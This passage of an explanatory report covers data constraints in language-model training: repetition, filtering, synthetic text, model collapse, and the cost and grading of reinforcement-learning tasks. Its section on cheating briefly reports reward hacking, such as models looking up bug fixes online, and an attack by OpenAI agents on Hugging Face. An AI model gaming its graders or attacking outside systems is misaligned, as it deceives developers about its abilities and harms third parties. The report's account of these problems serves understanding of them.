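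Much of this advantage now seems to have come from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularized autoregressive ones. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the gain mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation directly, using 257-million-parameter models and 100 million unique tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so this reversal does not show that the autoregressive model was better. The two were also close at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The threefold gain from diffusion and the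 twofold gain from regularization probably don't multiply, since both seem to come largely from preventing the same overfitting.

### Repeating only part of the text

Developers usually repeat their best or scarcest text and mix it with plentiful new text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes two examples. The recipe for OLMo 3, an openly documented model, limits any one part of the data to four to seven passes, and Microsoft's Phi-4 report shows gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

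Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In one series, the scarce text was German and the plentiful text was English web text. They found that a developer can reuse the scarce text 15 to 20 times before performance on it suffers, because the new text in the rest of the mixture limits overfitting. Choosing a larger set of slightly worse text can work even better. After 30 billion training tokens, a mixture built around the top 1% of documents by quality reached a loss of 2.80, while one that drew on the top 10% reached 2.33 (lower is better).

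The spacing of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong's models read each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of returning to it in later epochs, the loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, over a hundred times the increase in the 300-million-parameter example. Heavy repetition also hurt performance more on computer code than on books, which Chai and Xiong link to code being more predictable. This is unfortunate for developers who want to repeat code because good code is scarce.

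### What small experiments show about frontier models

Ni and colleagues ran the largest of these repetition experiments, on coding models. Training each model took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations by the 6ND rule, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens to train models from scratch, while frontier developers have trillions.

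The case for moderate repetition probably holds at other scales. The penalty Chai and Xiong calculate for repetition depends on the ratio of text to parameters, and a second epoch kept nearly all its value at every model size they tested. At 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs give a z of 0.6 and a predicted penalty of about 0.01 bits per byte, regardless of model size. Muennighoff and colleagues' result at 8.7 billion parameters, far outside Chai and Xiong's range, is consistent with that.

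Heavy repetition can hurt a larger model even when it helps a smaller one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) tested mixtures of generic web text and 100 million tokens of scarce text, with the scarce text making up 80% of what the model saw. On mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with sixteen passes over the scarce text than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes were clearly better, even though training was half as long. On two other collections, using the number of passes that was best at 80 million parameters would have raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 and 2.49, both very large increases. However, the larger model saw only about two tokens per parameter at eight passes, so these results apply more to extreme data shortage than to four epochs on a large corpus.

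The same consideration limits what ensembles and strong regularization offer in the near future. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, a developer with 60 trillion unique tokens, the low end of what the estimated stock implies, would need a model with 420 trillion parameters. A training run of Grok 4's size would use about 2 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. Ensembles and strong regularization may well still help at less extreme ratios, but probably by less, because a model with plenty of text per parameter overfits less.

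Even the full 3.75-fold gain would not remove the limit. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, 3.75 times as much text cuts the part of the loss due to finite data by 38%. At 20 tokens per parameter and with compute growing fivefold a year, a single training run would use the whole stock a little over a year and a half later than it would without the gain.

Chai and Xiong's formula was fitted to dense models, so it is unclear whether N should count all of a sparse model's parameters or only the active ones. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that it should include the inactive ones. They trained a dense autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters and a sparse one with 8 billion, of which 1 billion were active, each on one billion tokens for 96 epochs, and the sparse model did worse. If that holds for frontier models, developers of sparse models will have to be more careful about repeating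 data than their number of tokens per active parameter suggests.

Most of these studies judge models mainly by their loss. But Ni and colleagues found that a model's loss on new text can rise while its benchmark scores hold steady or improve, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Some runs that seem harmful when judged by loss may therefore have produced good models.

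## Better filtering and machine-written text

Besides training on the same text repeatedly, developers can change the text by selecting better documents from the web, or by having a model rewrite documents or write new ones. Selection reduces the number of tokens, and a model can generate as many as a developer will pay for, so the value of both methods depends on how much a model learns per token.

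### From web pages to a training set

According to *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), the makers of large open training sets extract the text from each Common Crawl page, use simple rules to discard junk such as very short texts, delete duplicate and near-duplicate pages, and keep the documents that a trained classifier rates as high quality. Some then add other sources, such as Wikipedia and books. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the main choices by training models that differed only in their data. They scored the models on CORE, an average over 22 tests on which guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

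The method used to extract text from web pages affects how well a model performs, because a page's code is full of menus, notices and advertisements. A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, and 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text from two stricter extraction programs. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that different extractors produce datasets with substantially different pages, and that combining them yields up to 71% more tokens at the same benchmark performance. *AICC* (2025) describes a newer approach in which a small language model labels the parts of each page worth keeping.

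Removing duplicates makes memorization less likely and the remaining text more varied. Li and colleagues compared two ways of finding duplicates, and the scores differed by at most 0.2 points.

Li and colleagues found the quality classifier to be the key step. Their classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighboring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of the text they wanted, then kept the highest-scoring 10% of the documents they filtered. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a classifier whose examples of good text were curated web pages, Wikipedia and books. Li and colleagues instead used answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, which raised CORE by 3.5 points over an approximation of the GPT-3 mix. Asking a language model whether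 each document was helpful worked less well than their classifier, and human judgments of quality had limited value.

Mixing other sources into web text does not always help. When Li and colleagues drew a third of the training data from Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers, models trained on weaker web datasets gained 1.4 to 2.2 points, but a model trained on web text that had passed the classifier lost 1.2 points.

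### What better data alone are worth

The table compares 7-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues trained on about 140 billion tokens each. DCLM-Baseline is the dataset they built from their best choices.

| Dataset | CORE score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, scored 41.9 even with twice as many training tokens. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's lead. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they found between the training data and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, the model's score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

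But "quality" here means usefulness for particular tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from a team at Apple, describes a method that selects web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. A model trained on pages selected for ten standard tests had the best average on those ten. On 39 other tests, it scored 44.2%, behind a model trained on pages selected for those 39 (46.4%) and a model trained on DCLM-Baseline (46.3%). *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifier filtering improves test results but doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting the high-quality text that the classifier learned to recognize. Training on the filtered web can work better than training on that high-quality text.

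### Strict filters and scarce text

Li and colleagues cut 240 trillion tokens of raw text to 3.8 trillion. Much of the loss has little to do with quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that the English-language filter alone keeps 28% of the tokens, so a developer who wants other languages can keep far more.

A training run of Grok 4's size needs about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, which would take eleven passes over DCLM-Baseline. Filtering the same raw text with RefinedWeb's simpler rules leaves about 24 trillion tokens, so two passes would be enough.

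By training on a selected tenth of its web text, the Apple team matched the performance of the whole collection with 4.7 times less compute. Since the best number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, that means about 2.2 times fewer tokens. Each selected token was therefore worth roughly 2.2 ordinary ones, but the filter discarded nine tokens for each one it kept. Such strict filtering helps a developer who is short of compute but hurts one with enough compute to train on everything.

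The best share of the text to keep should therefore rise with compute, and the Apple team found that it rose from 3% at 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23. If it kept rising at that rate, a developer would do best to use the whole collection once compute reached about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. This extrapolation is crude because nearly all the team's models used less than 10^22 operations. It also concerns text that had already passed the simpler rules.

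Mohri and colleagues asked whether even those rules become harmful. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models on both raw and filtered versions, repeating the text as often as it helped. On the smallest sample, a 15-million-parameter model always did worse with raw text than with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with raw text than with any of the five filters tested. Adding two documents with shuffled words for every existing one also improved a 330-million-parameter model after long enough training. Presumably a large model can learn from shuffled documents which words tend to occur together without confusing those documents with normal ones.

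For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on raw text will begin to outperform training on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's compute, a level developers would reach around 2030 if compute kept growing fivefold a year. The projection covers only dense models and is based mainly on loss. Filters can improve test scores without improving loss, so they might remain worthwhile for longer. Still, work by both groups supports the general point that strict filtering makes less sense as compute outgrows text.

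### How much "algorithmic progress" is better data

Researchers often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which usually means any reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates this reduction at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, although their algorithms do not look that different.

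According to the newsletter, the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument that much of the difference comes from data. In a 2025 essay, Millidge pointed out that developers had moved from raw web text to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. They had also put great effort into obtaining it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

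*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested the idea by training models on combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, chosen to represent the years 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes in architecture, optimization and other settings. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is a filtered selection from a crawl of the whole web. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

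The two gains do not simply multiply. If they did, they would together be worth 44 times the compute, but the experimenters measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Better data could account for most of the measured improvement, even if recipes had not improved.

The largest models in this experiment used one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's estimated compute, so the results probably overstate the importance of data relative to training recipes. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, and many recipe improvements prevent training failures that occur only in large models. The experimenters scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and expect that tests of coding or problem solving would give very different numbers. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal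 opinions, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because these tests reward training on ordinary English prose.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives more weight to algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's description of its experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and from Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not measure the effect of better data.

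Both explanations probably hold, and the share due to data at the frontier is unknown. Most of the datasets in the Patel experiment were selected from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain came largely from choosing better among the same pages. Developers cannot keep improving selection indefinitely, and they have less reason to filter strictly as models grow.

### Rewriting documents and generating new ones

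Developers make synthetic pretraining text in two main ways, which *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) calls web rephrasing and textbook-style generation. In web rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page, for instance as cleaner prose or as questions and answers. In textbook-style generation, a model writes instructional text that does not restate any particular page.

Rewriting is already common. Nvidia's open collection Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text. Nvidia rewrote the lowest-quality pages once and the best pages in five styles. The Apple team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each. A model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 64.9% on ten tests, compared with 63.3% for one trained on text cleaned with RefinedWeb's rules. On MMLU, one of the ten, the scores were 60.8% and 54.6%. Part of this gain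 may come from differences other than rewriting, since Nvidia also removed duplicates more thoroughly.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rewriting. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores over 12 tests. A model trained only on FineWeb's high-quality pages scored 11.8. In the other runs, half of the tokens were rewrites of pages from the same collection.

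| Form of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.1 |
| Textbook-style extraction of facts | 11.8 |

The best unmodified web collection, DCLM-Baseline, scored 13.8. Text paraphrased in a formal style scored lower, so this kind of rewriting helped less than choosing better pages. The more structured formats beat DCLM-Baseline, though some of their advantage may come from resembling the tests, which mostly consist of questions and include a set of math word problems.

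Newly written text did less well in the same study. Cosmopedia, a collection of such texts, scored 10.3, below FineWeb's high-quality pages but above its low-quality pages, which scored 8.8. Hugging Face built most of the prompts for Cosmopedia around extracts from web pages, but the texts are not rewrites of those pages. One collection is too little evidence to judge newly written text in general, and Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models as evidence of how much synthetic text can achieve.

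Rewriting is also becoming cheaper. Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to produce FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens. They report that it outperforms earlier synthetic collections and costs up to 30 times less to generate. The Patel experiment left open whether developers gain more from rewriting a small, good collection than from training on it for several epochs.

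### Model collapse

If models write more and more of the web, later models will train partly on the output of earlier ones. Their quality can then decline with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguished an early stage, when models lose rare cases, from a late stage, when their output no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

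Rare cases disappear because of sampling. Suppose a fact appears once in a training set and a model learns the frequency of every fact perfectly. If this model writes a new training set of the same size, the fact will appear once on average, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. The next model then cannot learn the fact or pass it on. If every generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the fact has a 73% chance of being gone after five generations and 84% after ten. A fact with 20 mentions in the original set has only a 3% chance of being gone after ten generations.

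This example assumes that each new dataset replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), proposed accumulating real and synthetic data instead. A fact in the real text then stays in every later training set, even if models fail to reproduce it.

Accumulation also keeps small errors from building up. Take a model that only has to learn an average, and let V be the expected squared error when it learns from one batch of real data. With replacement, each generation estimates the average from a new batch produced by the last generation and adds another V of error:

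error after t generations = tV

With accumulation, the newest batch is only one of t batches, so its error counts for 1/t of the estimate. Squaring gives 1/t², and the total is

error after t generations = V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10V with replacement and 1.55V with accumulation. Language models are far more complicated. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds a sharp difference for Gaussian distributions, where complete replacement makes collapse inevitable but keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

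*Context Collapse* describes a less reassuring result, "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress in generalizing. This is compatible with the benefits of accumulation. If a fixed share of the training text is wrong in a consistent way, adding more of the same mixture will not remove the resulting error. That error limits how good a model can become, but it does not make each generation worse than the last. The limit depends on how wrong the synthetic text is.

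In practice, developers do not need to discard human text. The 240 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues collected all date from before 2023, when machine-written text was probably a small part of the web, and they remain available. Newer pages are harder to sort, and Mohri and colleagues consider it unclear whether the growing share of machine-written text in Common Crawl will be harmful.

### Where new information comes from

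Even with accumulation, the model in the example never does better than one trained on the real batch alone. A model's unchecked output contains no information about the world beyond what the model has already learned. Synthetic text can still help a model get more from its training data, as when Kim and colleagues' eight-model ensemble wrote text for a single small model. But the text can teach a model something its training data did not contain only if it draws on another source of information.

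One possible source of machine-written text is a stronger model. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation from ever-better frontier models explains most of the improvement in how efficiently models run. Distillation helps smaller developers catch up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

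Rewritten text gets most of its information from the original documents. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriting model trained with reinforcement learning to improve a document's quality while preserving its meaning, structure and length. Niklaus and colleagues' results suggest that the rewriting model's own knowledge adds little. A student model with 6.2 billion parameters scored 16.9 when trained on math-style rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter model, and 16.7 when the rewrites came from a 27-billion-parameter model. If the students had been learning mainly from the rewriting model's knowledge, the larger one should have helped more. But even the smaller rewriting model was fully trained, while the students had seen only 21 billion tokens, so they may have learned some of what it knew. Rewriting therefore makes better use of existing human text but does not add many new facts to it.

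A checker can add information that neither the model nor the documents contain. If a model solves 30% of math problems correctly, a checker that accepts every right answer and rejects nine out of ten wrong ones leaves a set in which 81% of the answers are right. The model can then train on that set. The gain depends on how reliable the checker is. A program can often test code or a numerical answer easily, but there is no comparable test for most essays or business plans.

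## Practice tasks for reinforcement learning

Each training task in reinforcement learning (RL) has a prompt with instructions for the model, an environment where the model works, and a grader that checks the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell tasks to them, and published the results in Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model is instructed to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares that table with a reference solution. In coding, the environment is often a software project with a known bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

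The model attempts each task many times, and developers use the scores to adjust it. They can also save the successful attempts and train models to imitate them. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies lagging behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large RL systems are hard to build.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares a model's attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely. Suppose a model tries a task 64 times and succeeds once, with one point for success and none for failure. The average is 1/64, so the success gets about +0.98 and each failure about −0.02. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every attempt gets zero and the model learns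 nothing from them.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing in some tasks that the model always fails, because it may start to solve them after training on the others. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace that task with a harder one.

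Even a well-chosen task provides little information for the number of tokens it requires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while in RL with machine-checkable tasks the model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a result. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. At a 2% success rate it carries only about 0.14 bits, because failure is nearly certain. At that rate, 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each would use 32 million tokens and yield about nine bits.

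### What a task costs

Barber and Denain mostly heard prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Environments cost extra, although hundreds of tasks can share one. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use.

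The computing power can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated it from the price that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which was $15 per million tokens of output. They expected attempts to average 500,000 tokens within a year, with 64 attempts per task:

500,000 × 64 × $15/1,000,000 = $480 per training run

They assumed that developers would use each task in five runs and spend a total of $2,400 on computing for it. At that level of spending, they argued, buying poor tasks to save money makes little sense because it wastes the computing. They therefore predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

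The three of them run Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their estimate also uses a retail price. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese summary of a podcast recorded in July 2026, relays an estimate that Anthropic keeps at least 85% of what it charges for this kind of access. At a similar margin, computing that retails for $2,400 would cost the developer about $360. The retail price is the right one only if the developer could otherwise have sold that computing power to customers.

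The prediction about task prices came true for the most expensive tasks. According to the same podcast, developers now pay more than $10,000 for the best coding tasks. But cheap tasks still exist. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, head of Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks, gives a price range of $50 to $10,000.

### Cheating and quality control

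Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking more often than any other quality of a good task. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A model that is supposed to fix a bug might instead look up the solution online, or find the repair in a later version of the project that the developer forgot to remove. One founder said it takes many rounds of checking to close such gaps. Interviewees thought models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) treats the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of it.

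Hard tasks need especially accurate graders. The checker in the previous section accepted every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. When the model solved 30% of problems, 81% of the accepted answers were right. If the model solves only 2%, just 17% of the accepted answers are right, and training would mostly reinforce mistakes and tricks. To get back to 81%, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 200.

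Practice tasks are hard to produce quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy and that the main limit on growth is managing them and checking their work. A researcher said it is hard to ensure that contractors do not have a language model write the tasks. Another complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

Some people took this as a reason for optimism, because if RL had so far relied on poor environments, good ones might bring a sudden jump in ability. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) describes this argument, and its title makes the author's skepticism clear.

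### Spending on tasks and on computing

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the next year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic's computing costs have since grown very fast. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about nine days, though the $10 billion presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

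Newer figures for spending on tasks are less reliable. The podcast that 许 summarizes puts the leading developers' combined budgets for RL environments at well over $10 billion for 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, an interview with the head of the data company Labelbox, says that every leading Western developer spends over $1 billion a year on training data, a broader category than RL environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments.

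Mercor's revenue provides a rough check on claims about how many tasks customers buy. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion in July 2026, or about $167 million a month, with 60% to 70% going to contractors. Foody said that some customers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and mentioned $2,000 as a price for legal tasks. An order that size at that price would cost $100 million a month, three fifths of Mercor's revenue. Either such large orders are rare or most of the tasks in them cost much less than $2,000.

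### Whether models can make their own tasks

Software companies have an unusual advantage because programmers have already written both problems and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started from 450,000 proposed code changes on the website GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project. The system kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the proposed changes. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost between $4 million and $43 million. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

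SWE-smith creates new bugs in working code. It can have a model introduce a subtle error, change the code by fixed rules, undo an old fix, or combine several bugs. It keeps only the bugs that make at least one existing test fail. The model that makes a task doesn't need to be able to solve it, because introducing a bug is easier than finding one that someone else introduced. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests the same approach for AI research, where a developer could plant a bug in a training program and reward a model for finding it.

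Foody argues that people remain essential in most other fields. A model can fill an imaginary law firm's folders with emails and contracts, but a person has to judge which legal memos are good. A company that wants to improve Anthropic's model Fable, he says, cannot rely on Fable to write the rubric, the list of criteria for grading its own mistakes. Fable might get half the criteria right, which is not accurate enough for training. He makes exceptions for coding; for cybersecurity, where an attacking model and a defending model can test each other; and for weaker models that learn from stronger ones.

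Mercor profits if Foody is right, but the exceptions he allows match the other side's examples. Models can make good tasks when a program can check the answer or when the task-maker knows it in advance. Neither condition holds for a slide presentation. Erdil and colleagues add that automatically generated tasks tend to be less varied, so even in coding, many of them may not replace a smaller number of carefully written ones.

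### Whether skills transfer

If training on some tasks improved a model at everything else, developers would not need tasks for every occupation. *What are we scaling?* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this approach would have no future if developers were close to a system that learned the way people do.

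Greenblatt, who debated him on the podcast in August 2026, expects developers to train models in a very wide range of environments where success depends on learning quickly from feedback. A model could then learn an engineer's job at a chip factory after starting it, without any training tasks from that factory. He says that today's best models can understand a large body of unfamiliar code in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. By his estimate, a model from early 2025 might have matched what a person could understand in a day.

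Patel replied that very bright people are often ineffective in fields they don't know, and gave the example of a recent graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt thought that someone who learns quickly would do well given time to train and talk to people. Patel saw the disagreement as an empirical question about how well skills carry over from tasks with clear answers to work such as running Google.

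They also disagreed about what spending shows. Patel pointed to Google's interest in Mechanize, a company with about 35 employees. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Greenblatt answered that leading developers spend perhaps ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which is a small part of the economy but would bring it to a halt if it disappeared. The comparison is a fair reply to the idea that developers could do without expert data, but Greenblatt claimed only that removing the last two doublings of such data would make little difference. He also credits better environments mostly to research on how to design them and to work done by AI. Google might be paying for knowledge of how to design environments instead of a stock of expert answers.

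There is little direct evidence on transfer. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an openly available model, on 1,800 tasks using about $500,000 of computing. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody said it also improved considerably on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, and on an older Mercor test that lacks the folders of documents used in training. This suggests the model learned something more general than how to search those folders. But Mercor chose the tests and sells the tasks, and Foody gave no figures for the other improvements. All three tests also cover similar professional work.

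People who sell training tasks report more limited transfer. A founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but that training on them does not carry over as well to other abilities. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI says that some generalization happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". He expects models from different companies to diverge as each company chooses what to train on.

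Greenblatt's best evidence is that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even in fields where work is hard to grade, such as essay writing. However, developers also changed pretraining and much else in those years, and they bought tasks and rubrics in many of these fields. A clean test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but leave out one occupation's tasks for one copy, and then compare the two on that occupation.

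### New abilities or better odds

RL can only reinforce something that the model does at least once. Some researchers therefore suspect that RL brings out abilities already present in the base model (the model before RL). A base model that solves a task in 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 73%, the trained model is as likely to succeed in one attempt as the base model was in 64. That is very useful, but the base model could already find the solution.

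To show that RL had created a new ability, researchers would need tasks that the trained model solves and the base model does not solve in any reasonable number of attempts. The tasks that interviewees described, which start at 0% and become learnable later, are not enough, because a model can score 0% on a task that it would solve with more attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and one with a rate of 0.1% has an 88% chance.

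Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attribute 18 months of improvement to RL and other training after pretraining. If they are right about the base model, developers can gain a great deal without more pretraining. The source of the models' abilities remains unclear, partly because OpenAI also continued next-token training on new data during this period.

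For long tasks, the distinction may not matter much. A model that gets each step of a ten-step job right 60% of the time completes the job in 0.6% of attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 97%, it completes the job 74% of the time. Every step was already within the model's abilities, but an employer would see it go from almost never completing the job to usually completing it. RL still needs a first success, so a model that never gets one of the steps right will not learn it from a grade on the whole job. Developers can give partial credit for individual steps, start with easier tasks or show the model a human solution, but each takes additional work.

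### Work without a cheap grader

Even coding is hard to grade in some respects. Many solutions may pass a project's tests, but an experienced engineer would prefer the ones that will be easier to maintain. For essays, legal memos and slide presentations, developers use rubrics. Foody says a good rubric has to cover perhaps ten ways to make a good presentation and dozens of possible mistakes. Mercor has people and software check whether rubric scores agree with expert judgment.

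Training tasks also need to be longer. Foody says that most take an agent less than ten hours, and that developers will need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Longer tasks cost more to write, attempt and grade. Most people also tell him that 60% to 70% of their work involves other people, but he guesses that only about 1% of tests measure how well a model deals with people. Mercor plans to add simulated coworkers, though it is unclear how realistically they will behave.

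In laboratory work, the grade may depend on a physical experiment. Kourabi and Patel say that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000. Tasks such as running a company or persuading a legislature can't be repeated 64 times from the same starting point at any price. Developers would have to train on simulations, learn from the few real outcomes they can observe, or rely on transfer from work that is easier to grade.

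## Permission, price and private data

Developers lack access to some text they could train on because its owner refuses permission or wants payment. A much larger amount of text has never been on the public web.

### Instructions to crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler may visit. The convention dates from 1994, and obeying it is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026) lists the file's limits. For example, a site cannot use it to state a price or to check that a visitor identifying itself as GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, is genuine. A site that wants to refuse training but allow search can do so only if the company uses a separate crawler or label for each.

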